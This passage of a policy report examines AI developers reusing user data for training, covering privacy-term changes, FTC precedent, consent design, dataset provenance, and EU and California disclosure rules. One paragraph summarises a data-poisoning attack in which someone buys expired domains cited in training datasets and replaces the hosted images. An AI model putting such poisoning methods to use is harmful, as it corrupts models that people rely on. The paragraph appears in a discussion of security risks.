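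Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms. Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users had turned the setting on. After the change, it trained on them unless users turned the setting off. Even with the setting off, Anthropic could use conversations that it had flagged for safety review or that users had submitted as feedback.

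Anthropic asked each active user, which is more than many companies do, but the setting that allowed training was already on, so someone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training. Anthropic also limited the change to "new or resumed chats", which protects old conversations that people leave alone. But a user who reopens a 2024 conversation about a custody dispute to ask one more question may make the whole conversation available for training.

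Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for developers, set different defaults for different customers in 2026. According to its *Updates to Terms of Service*, Vercel would train on the code and AI chats of customers on its free plan, and share this data with other AI developers, unless they opted out. Customers on its paid Pro plan were opted out by default, and large business customers can't opt in. Free users who opted out by March 31 kept all their data from being used or shared this way. Those who opted out later could stop future sharing, but Vercel warned that it couldn't "unshare" what it had already passed on. It said it would remove personal information and passwords before sharing any data.

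Starlink, the satellite internet service, changed its privacy policy in January 2026 so that it could use personal information "to train our machine learning or artificial intelligence models". X, which Elon Musk also controls, had added almost the same phrase to its policy in 2023. Starlink also added "third-party collaborators" to the list of who may receive the data, without defining them (Duong, 2026, *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally*). Customers who don't want these collaborators to train on their data have to opt out. In the same update, Starlink removed a statement that it did not knowingly sell user information. The removal doesn't prove that Starlink sells any, but customers can no longer hold it to that statement.

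### Meta removes the word "train"

Meta's new terms of October 2026 for business accounts on Facebook, Instagram and its other services would have let it crawl any website associated with an account. It could then use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products (quoted in Cole, 2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*). A newspaper that blocked Meta's crawlers in robots.txt but advertised on Facebook might therefore have given permission by contract. Heer (2026), in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way to refuse except by deleting the account, and suggested that the terms would give Meta some protection if its fair use arguments failed in court.

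Nieman Lab revealed the terms on October 15. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that the next day Meta deleted "train" and limited the clause to "advertising and business products". On October 23 Meta postponed the start date from October 30 to November 20, and on November 5 it withdrew the terms indefinitely. By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions, and Britain's competition authority had opened an investigation.

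Ortutay and Ciobanu (2026) report in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* that Meta said it only wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites and wasn't changing how it used crawlers. If so, it could have written a much narrower clause. Meta deleted "train" but kept "develop" and "improve", and a company can develop an advertising product by training a model. An American publishers' association also argued that by asking for permission, Meta was implicitly admitting that it needed permission. That goes too far, because companies often ask for rights they may already have in order to avoid a lawsuit.

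These changes differ in who had to act and in how they treated older material:

| Change | How to stay out | Older material |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer accounts | Turn off a setting | Excluded unless the user resumes an old chat |
| Vercel, free plan | Turn off a setting by March 31 | No general exemption for code already stored |
| Vercel, paid Pro plan | Do nothing | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
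| Meta, business accounts (withdrawn) | Apparently only by deleting the account | "Any content" on associated websites |

### Tracking thousands of edits

Journalists or campaigners noticed the cases above. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied policy changes more systematically in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI developers in five countries, up to August 2025. Software matched each sentence in one version with the most similar sentence in the next. If the two were similar enough, the researchers counted an edit; otherwise, they counted a deletion or an addition. They found 3,463 changes, which two researchers sorted by topic.

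Most changes concerned the data developers collect from their own users. Many coincided with product launches, while changes that followed a regulator's action tended to come later. For example, OpenAI added information on training about a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. The researchers caution that such timing doesn't prove what caused the changes.

Some edits weakened earlier assurances. Mistral, a French developer, once said it used "best practices" to filter out personal data and later changed this to "good practices". In May 2025 it deleted a statement that it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training on it, though it may have continued those efforts.

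The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than ordinary software policies in 2019. Readers needed a college education to follow them, according to a standard readability formula. About three quarters of sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", although this measure is crude because such words can be accurate. The researchers judged that only OpenAI's and Mistral's main policies explained how to opt out of training. Other developers may explain it on separate help pages.

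The study leaves out the general privacy policies of Google and Meta because most of their text isn't about AI. That makes sense for a study of chatbots, but these two companies hold some of the largest archives of old personal data. The results therefore cover new chats better than old emails and photos. A separate 2025 study by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford found that six leading American developers all appeared to train on users' chats by default.

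### The American rule on retroactive changes

The United States has no general principle of purpose limitation, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It has treated some retroactive changes of terms as both.

The FTC's first case of this kind was against Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses. Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), Gateway began renting customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers in April 2003, along with the age range and gender of their children. In June it replaced its promise with a statement that it might give customers' details to "reputable companies" from time to time. It didn't alert existing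 customers, and it kept renting out information they had given under the old promise.

The FTC said that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking its promise and by failing to tell them about the new policy. It also said that applying the new policy to information collected earlier was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A mother who ordered a reading course in 2001 could have refused to give her address if she had known what would happen to it, but by 2003 Gateway already had it.

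Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) barred it from applying any future material change to information it already held unless the customer opted in. This was stricter than Gateway's original policy, which had offered only an opt-out if its practices changed. A company that reserves the right to change its terms may therefore not have the right to apply the changes to data it has already collected.

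But the order bound only Gateway, was due to expire in September 2024, and came from a settlement in which the company admitted no violation. The FTC (2004) also said in a letter that the order didn't alter a separate financial privacy law, which lets banks share some customer data unless people opt out.

The agency used the same reasoning in 2023 against 1Health, a genetic testing company also known as Vitagene. In 2020, 1Health had added supermarket chains and supplement makers to the list of businesses that might receive customers' data, without notifying people who had already sent in their DNA. It agreed to pay $75,000 and to get express consent before sharing health data, including data collected before the change. The FTC's consumer protection director at the time said the law prohibits companies from "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data".

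On February 13, 2024, the agency extended this reasoning to AI in a blog post. It warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started using customers' data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The FTC promised to act against companies "surreptitiously re-writing" their policies this way. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late, pointing to Google's edit seven months earlier. But that edit is a poor example because it concerned public web pages, not data that customers had given Google under a promise.

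The 2024 blog post isn't a binding rule, and it leaves open whether a company can turn training on by default and apply the change to old data if it announces this in a large pop-up. Such a change is retroactive but hardly surreptitious. The Gateway order would have required opt-in consent, while the 2024 warning seems aimed mainly at companies that hide what they are doing. Anthropic largely avoided the question by leaving old chats out. Vercel's treatment of code that free users had already stored is harder to reconcile with the Gateway approach, although Vercel announced the change openly and gave them time to refuse.

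The agency has since been less active on this point. Under new leadership, it removed at least three older posts about AI from its website in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* names two deleted posts, neither of which is the terms-of-service warning. Naidu reported that 36 civil society groups asked the agency to suspend Meta's announced plan to use people's AI chats to personalize advertisements.

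The FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid was the first privacy case of this type under Chair Andrew Ferguson, according to the law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). OkCupid had broken its existing policy instead of rewriting it, so the case didn't test retroactive changes. Venable also notes that, unlike many earlier orders, this one doesn't require the company to set up a privacy program. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought any case against a company for rewriting its terms to train AI on old data.

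### How many people notice

A company that relies on notice needs people to read it, and most don't. In an experiment that Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch published in 2018, 543 university students signed up for an invented social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this and other planted clauses. Someone who has used an app for ten years probably has even less patience for revised terms than these students had for the terms of an unfamiliar site.

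People also know little about how others reuse what they post. In a 2018 survey of 268 Twitter users by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, few had known that researchers could study their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. Their answers depended on details such as the topic and whether the researchers would quote them. The survey came years before ChatGPT, so awareness may be higher now.

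Very few studies measure how many people refuse to let their data be used for AI training. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out. Many participants misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do. Companies know their own opt-out rates but rarely publish them.

The other 93% did not necessarily approve. In 2025 noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI. noyb was fighting Meta's plans at the time, and people often object in surveys to things they tolerate in practice. The two surveys also covered different people and services. Still, together they suggest that many people who don't want companies to train on their data never opt out.

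Publicity can lead more people to opt out. In 2021 the health service in England planned to collect patients' records from family doctors for research and planning unless patients refused. After extensive press coverage, more than a million people opted out in one month, and the government postponed the plan. Even so, only about 5% of patients had opted out of such uses of their health data by the following year. It is hard to say how many of the rest were content with the plan and how many had never heard of it.

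### Opt-out or fresh consent

Supporters of opt-out can fairly say that asking for fresh consent would leave developers with very little data, mainly because people ignore requests. In 2023, Yvonne de Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of how researchers obtain consent to reuse medical records. In the one study that compared both methods, 21% of patients agreed when they had to opt in, while 95.6% stayed in when they could opt out. The two groups presumably had similar views about research, so most of the difference came from the default.

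Those who opt in may also be unrepresentative. In the studies that de Man's team reviewed, they were more often men and tended to have more education and higher incomes. If the same happened with AI training, models might learn less about how poorer people write or what they need to know. This is a serious argument, but the companies that make it don't apply it consistently. Vercel's defaults draw on free-plan users and leave out paying ones, and Meta's training posts come from people who keep their accounts public, so neither group is representative even with an opt-out.

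Any one person's posts make little difference to a model trained on trillions of tokens, and most people will never be harmed by their inclusion. But that is little comfort to someone whose messages turn up in a chatbot's answers, as happened with the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda. The risk depends on how private the text is and how much of it the model memorizes, so the argument that inclusion does little harm is much stronger for a public restaurant review than for Tomasz's diary.

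Supporters of fresh consent reply that an opt-out moves the work onto people who gave their data under different terms. Those people must notice the change, understand it and find the right setting before the deadline, for every service they have used. The evidence on notice strongly supports this argument. An opt-out is least useful to people who have stopped using a service or have died, and their data is the oldest.

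A consent screen doesn't guarantee a considered decision either. The students who agreed to give up their first-born child had clicked to accept. In field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, Christine Utz and colleagues found in 2019 that small changes in the design of cookie notices strongly affected what people chose. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% would actively consent to third-party cookies if the notice left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately. Cookies offer visitors no obvious benefit, so people might be more willing to share data with a chatbot they like, but the company that designs the consent screen still has considerable influence over what they choose.

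A fairer screen would give "yes" and "no" equal prominence, select neither in advance, and require active users to pick one. Anthropic came close to this by requiring users to respond before they could continue, but its switch was preselected. Without that preselection, the results would have been much better evidence of what users wanted. The company could leave out the data of anyone who never answered.

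The case for fresh consent is stronger for private material that a company already holds. The people who wrote it relied on the old terms and can't take it back, and many won't see the notice. An opt-out is easier to defend for new public posts, provided the company announces it prominently and lets people refuse before training starts, because they can then decide what to post. Developers say they need more data, but they haven't published tests showing how much worse a chatbot would be without people's old diaries and messages.

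## Documenting where training data came from

A company can ask for new consent only if somebody still knows who supplied the data and what they agreed to. That information belongs in the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from, who made it, under what terms, and what people have done to it since. Much of this record is often missing by the time a developer trains on the dataset.

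### How 800 Welsh stories lost their purpose

In an invented example, a charity in Cardiff asks people in 2013 to record a story from their childhood, so that learners of Welsh can hear natural speech. One volunteer, Gwen, talks about her mother's drinking. She signs a form that reserves the recording for language learners and lets her withdraw it by email. In 2017 a university writes to the 800 volunteers for permission to use the recordings in research on accents, and 600 agree. In 2021 a group of programmers merges the university's files with 30 other collections and puts everything online.

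| What the record should hold | Charity, 2013 | University, 2017 | Merged collection, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 800 volunteers who answered a radio appeal | 600 of the charity's volunteers | "31 speech datasets" |
| Date | March to June 2013 | March to June 2013 | 2021 |
| Original purpose | Helping people learn Welsh | Helping people learn Welsh; later, research on accents | "Speech technology" |
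| Terms in force | Language learners only | Noncommercial research | "Open license" |
| Consent | Signed form, with a right to withdraw | Second signed form | Blank |
| Later changes | None | Surnames removed, transcripts added | Recordings cut into ten-second clips |

The programmers cared about the language, length and license of each recording, so their spreadsheet had no column for purpose. They summarized the recordings' 31 purposes in two words. They also dated the collection by the year they assembled it and listed the wrong license. Although nobody lied, a developer who finds the collection in 2026 will see no reason not to train a voice generator on it.

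The developer needs the original purpose to apply the GDPR's compatibility test, and the date to work out which terms Gwen accepted. The record should include a copy of those terms, because a link usually leads to the current version. Everyone who changes the data should add to the record without deleting earlier entries. Oh et al. similarly recommend that researchers keep updating data protection impact assessments throughout a project.

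### Datasheets and machine-readable records

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The questions cover why a dataset was created, as well as its collection, cleaning, use, distribution and maintenance. The researchers advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

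Several questions deal directly with purpose drift. Creators explain why they made the dataset and whether they got the data from the people concerned or from someone else. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023), an adaptation for voice recordings, includes the questions about consent. Creators say whether they notified people, quote the exact language people agreed to, and say whether people can revoke consent later or "for certain uses". *Data Cards* (2022), a related format from Google, has prompts about when consent expires, who tracks it, and which changes to the data it allows.

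A full datasheet would have warned the developer about Gwen's recording. But datasheets are voluntary, and each one describes a single dataset in prose. Someone who merges 31 datasets has to read 31 documents and decide what to carry over.

Formats that software can read can make this easier. Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons introduced in 2024, is a standard format for describing datasets. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face generate Croissant files automatically, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring them for new datasets in 2025. An extension adds fields for how and when people collected the data. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 with fields for the intended use, the location of consent documents and the records of any datasets used to make the new one. With that last field, the programmers could have kept a link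 to the charity's form. However, software can't fill in a purpose that nobody wrote down, and most old datasets predate these formats.

### Wrong licenses and withdrawn faces

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), by the research group that later carried out "Consent in Crisis", audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers used in post-training. The researchers traced each dataset to its creators and compared the license they chose with the one listed on popular hosting sites. More than 70% had no license listed there, a share the researchers reduced to about 30% by looking up the originals. When the sites did list a license, it was wrong more than half the time and often more permissive than the creator's.

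The group published a larger audit in 2024, covering nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licenses, but more than 80% of the material across all the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. The restrictions were lost when the material was compiled into datasets, as they were with the Welsh recordings. Even a correct license wouldn't show how people expected their data to be used.

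Withdrawing a dataset doesn't correct the record either. In 2021 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators of two of them had withdrawn the data in 2019 after criticism. One was Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people. The other was DukeMTMC, made from surveillance video of people walking around Duke University. Researchers kept using both, partly through copies and derivatives, such as a set of cropped pedestrian images called DukeMTMC-ReID. Models trained on the faces also stayed online, some under licenses that allowed commercial use although the original data was for noncommercial research.

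Someone who downloads a derivative dataset may not know that the original is no longer available, let alone why. Microsoft said only that its research challenge was over, which would not have alerted anyone to an ethical problem.

### The EU's public summary

These audits covered datasets that anyone could inspect. For commercial models, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary has one part that identifies the model and describes the overall data, one on the data's sources, and one on copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

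The detail required in the second part varies by source. Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. For pages they crawled themselves, they must name the crawler, say when they collected the data and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. They must name private datasets bought from third parties only if the public already knows about them. It seems, then, that Google would have to name Spirit Airlines' messages if it trained such a model on them. A developer that bought a startup's chat logs without the public knowing would need to give only a general description.

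Section 2.4 of the template matters most to people who used a company's older services. The developer answers yes or no to whether it trained on data from chats with the model and from its other services, such as email or social media. If it used data from other services, it describes those services and marks whether the data was text, images, video or audio. It doesn't have to say when it collected the data, what terms applied then or what purpose it had stated. The Commission does require a collection period for crawled pages, so it is hard to justify omitting one for user data just to keep summaries simple.

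The size categories are also very broad. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the EU's AI Office for choosing approximate ranges over precise figures. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* shows that SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters, falls into the same top category for text (above 10 trillion tokens) as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

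Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they searched in January and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. The document for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest. It resembled the template but left out user data, and it answered the template's question about crawling with a statement that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

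The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can seek fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

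By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the lab believed should have one. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, gives small open developers most of the top grades. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mostly get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades somewhat favor developers with simple data, because the lab skips questions that don't apply. But the worst gaps don't depend on the scoring. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

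### What an early user can learn

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model, Meta confirms that it trained on data from "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram". The word "like" means it may have used other services too. A woman who has posted on Facebook since 2008 would learn from the summary that Meta used her kind of data, but not which years it came from. Meta also has a web page with a heading for the data's "intended purpose", but the text below it explains how posts help the models, not why people wrote them.

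The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluation gives Meta's section on user data 100% for usefulness, despite an overall grade of D+. Meta answered what the template required. The woman's questions remain unanswered mainly because the Commission didn't include them in the template.

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is more confusing. The company, which belongs to the same group as X, lists posts on X among its publicly available data. In the section on user data, it ticks "yes" for its other services but describes only conversations with Grok. If the woman turned straight to that section, she could easily conclude that her old tweets weren't involved. xAI says it leaves out users who have opted out. It gives a crawling period of January 2024 to June 2026, but a crawler can copy a tweet from 2009 in 2024.

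The same document covers an update, Grok 4.6, for which xAI also used "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor is a coding tool that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, bought. xAI doesn't say whether the data includes any from before the sale.

OpenAI is clearer about its own products. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and links to the settings for opting out. But it says that OpenAI "may use" people's interactions, so a particular user can't tell from it whether theirs were used. The summary dates the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Someone else may have collected the oldest pages, or the date may refer to when they were published. Either way, a person who wrote on a forum that year can find only a mention of "community and general-interest sites".

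Google's documentation is least helpful to users of its older services. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and refers to data from Google's products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps". Someone who started a blog on Google's Blogger service in 2005 can't tell from this wording whether the data includes their blog.

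Europeans can use these summaries to decide which companies to question under data protection law. The Commission also recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. That would help the forum user, but disclosure is voluntary, and the Commission mainly had copyright holders in mind.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, known as AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since January 2022, and exempts a few uses such as national defense. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, counts 12 kinds of information that developers must include in a high-level summary on their websites:

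- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the AI system's intended purpose
- the approximate number of data points
- the types of data points
- whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
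- when people collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The two dates improve on the European template. If a company disclosed that it began collecting messages in 2009 and first trained on them in 2024, readers would know that the new use came 15 years later. But a developer must describe only the purpose of the AI system, not the original purpose of the data.

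| Part of the record | Datasheet | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yes | Partly, depending on the type of source | Yes |
| Collection date | Yes | For crawled pages, not user data | Yes |
| Original purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Terms in force | Licenses and other restrictions | Only whether rightsholders licensed it | Only whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Consent | Yes, with the exact wording | No | No |
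| Later changes | Yes | Only some filtering | Yes, those the developer made |

xAI sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and destroys its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company said its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face.

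Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that this didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July, outside groups filed briefs supporting California. The digital policy group CAIDP, in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), expected the appeals court to rule later in the year. Meanwhile the law applies, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies working to comply.

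### Scores for disclosure

Researchers at Stanford run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In the 2025 edition, 13 developers averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed some criteria and added companies, which partly explains the drop. Training data was among the subjects developers disclosed least about.

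Two of the points concern data from a developer's own services. One is for naming the main services that supplied training data, and the other is for notifying users. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI no point for the first. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists Google's sources of such data as "Not disclosed", but Google got the second point because it links to its privacy policy when people create an account and when they click on their profile picture. Someone who opened a Google account in 2006 would have seen nothing about AI training then, and may never have had a reason to click on that picture since.

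### Why developers say so little

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the exact mix of data behind GPT-3 but gave no such information for GPT-4, and attributes this to growing competition. Competition is a reasonable argument for keeping the mix of sources and the filtering methods secret, since rivals could copy them. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the history of a company's own user data, because competitors can't copy Facebook's archive just by learning which years Meta used. The European template already lets developers keep the exact mix secret.

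CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. The objection doesn't fully answer xAI, because a selection of public material can be valuable even if each item belongs to someone else. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about its brief in the appeal, argues more broadly that people need this information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

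Developers also have a reason to withhold their sources that they rarely mention. Potential plaintiffs can use a list of sources to work out whom to sue, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows how expensive that can be. The AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries it had read by August mentioned none of the sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. One of the AI Act's stated aims is to help people enforce their rights, so developers can hardly object that disclosure makes it easier to sue them. Still, voluntary documentation puts honest developers at a disadvantage, because careful records give plaintiffs evidence that a careless competitor never creates. A legal duty to document sources removes that disadvantage only if regulators enforce it against everyone.

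Security is a more legitimate concern. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains that appeared in public lists of training images and replace the images hosted there. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to tamper with 0.01% of some large datasets. A full list of crawled pages could help such an attacker, though developers could give it to regulators in confidence or publish it after training. Disclosing when and under what terms old user data was collected carries little of this risk, because an attacker can't buy control of what people posted on Facebook in 2009.

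Better disclosure might still change little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares these rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. A food label helps because a shopper who reads it can decide not to buy the food, but the woman with the 2008 Facebook account can read Meta's summary only after the company has trained the model.

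## What models absorb from reused text

Even with a complete training summary, the woman with the 2008 Facebook account couldn't tell what her posts did to Meta's model. The way pretraining scores a model connects the posts she wrote for friends to the answers the model now gives strangers.

At each step, the software penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. The penalty is small if that probability was 0.8 and large if it was 0.01. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages about tipping in restaurants. Eighty, by Americans, continue with "twenty percent", and the other twenty, by Europeans, continue with "ten". If the model gives "twenty" a probability of q and "ten" the rest, its average penalty is

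−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.8. The model scores best by copying the proportions in the corpus.

If a chatbot always picks the likelier continuation, it answers "twenty" to everyone, including a tourist in Lyon, and never gives the answer of the European fifth of the writers. Real chatbots vary their wording and use the rest of the conversation, so a mention of euros might be enough to produce the European answer. But when a question contains no such hint, the default answer tends to come from the people who wrote most about the subject.

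### How 4% of the text became 22% of the training

Developers can change these proportions by repeating some sources and using only part of others. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. The figures it published in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) add up to 499 billion tokens:

| Source | Tokens | Share of the text | Share of training | Training share ÷ text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.7 |
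| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 |

WebText2, which came from Reddit links, therefore counted almost six times its size. Token for token, the model trained on it about eight times as often as on Common Crawl. (The published figures don't quite agree with each other. OpenAI also reported 2.9 passes over WebText2, which would make its share about 18% and its weight nearly five times its size.)

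OpenAI repeated the sources it considered better during training and accepted that the model might learn them a little too closely. As a result, the blogger's page about his father's dementia, which won two upvotes on Reddit, could influence the model much more than a page by an equally careful blogger whom nobody there had noticed.

Filters favor some writers too. *GLaM* (2021) describes one that Google built for a later model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites from other pages, then used it to score the rest of the web. They put "low-quality comment and forum pages" at the bottom of the range. The mother's reply about inhaler masks would likely score lower than an encyclopedia article on asthma, although a father might find her reply more useful.

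Google set the weight of each source partly by how well it worked in a smaller model. Researchers are still looking for better methods. *CausalMix* (2026) compares eight ways of weighting post-training data for a small model. The model's average scores on six tests range from 27.0 to 29.9, depending on the method. A developer can choose the mixture with the best scores without considering the attitudes of the people who wrote the text, but the model absorbs those attitudes too.

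People who worry about reusing text to train models often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the sources of the text affect the opinions a model expresses. The second is that they affect its conduct, such as how it reasons or whether it helps with a dangerous request. The third is that the change of purpose is harmful in itself, whatever the text contains. Researchers test the first two claims by changing the source and measuring the effect on the model.

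### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of political text. They continued pretraining two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in missing words), on six collections of similar size. Three came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news sites. The other three came from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit communities and, as the "center", communities that didn't discuss politics. The researchers used software to remove hateful posts, so any change in the models would come from fairly ordinary text.

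They then gave the models the 62 statements of the political compass test, which include the claim that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers. For RoBERTa, they left a blank in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to filling it with words like "agree" and "oppose". The test produces a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). That change was unusually large; on average, Reddit text moved the score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes.

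Small shifts in opinion also affected performance on practical tasks. When the researchers trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the one built on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on posts attacking Black people, against 88.0 for the one built on right-leaning Reddit. On posts attacking white people, the right-leaning version scored slightly higher, 86.9 to 86.2. Combining the partisan versions worked better than using any one of them, which suggests that a mixture of viewpoints is useful.

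Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the political compass test vague and its scoring unclear, and that the test focuses on Western debates. The probability a model assigns to a word when filling in a blank is also weak evidence of an opinion. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that partisan text shifts such answers in the expected direction, but weaker evidence of how much this matters in a chatbot.

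### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Some researchers now replace the whole corpus. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model of the same design, the "modern twin", on recent web pages.

The twin did better than talkie on standard tests. About half of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans rather than an older outlook. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to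 70%.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took almost 98% of their training text from Harvard's digitized books. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. To check the cutoff, they measured the model's surprise at descriptions of historical events, using the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, converted to bits and divided by the description's length in bytes. Surprise began to rise for events around the cutoff, while for a modern model it stayed roughly flat.

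The researchers also tested whether the style of the old books had shaped the model. They took multiple-choice questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing, and had another model rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s:

| Model | Modern wording | 1800s wording |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% correct | 40.0% correct |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% correct | 41.2% correct |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 66.2% correct | 54.0% correct |

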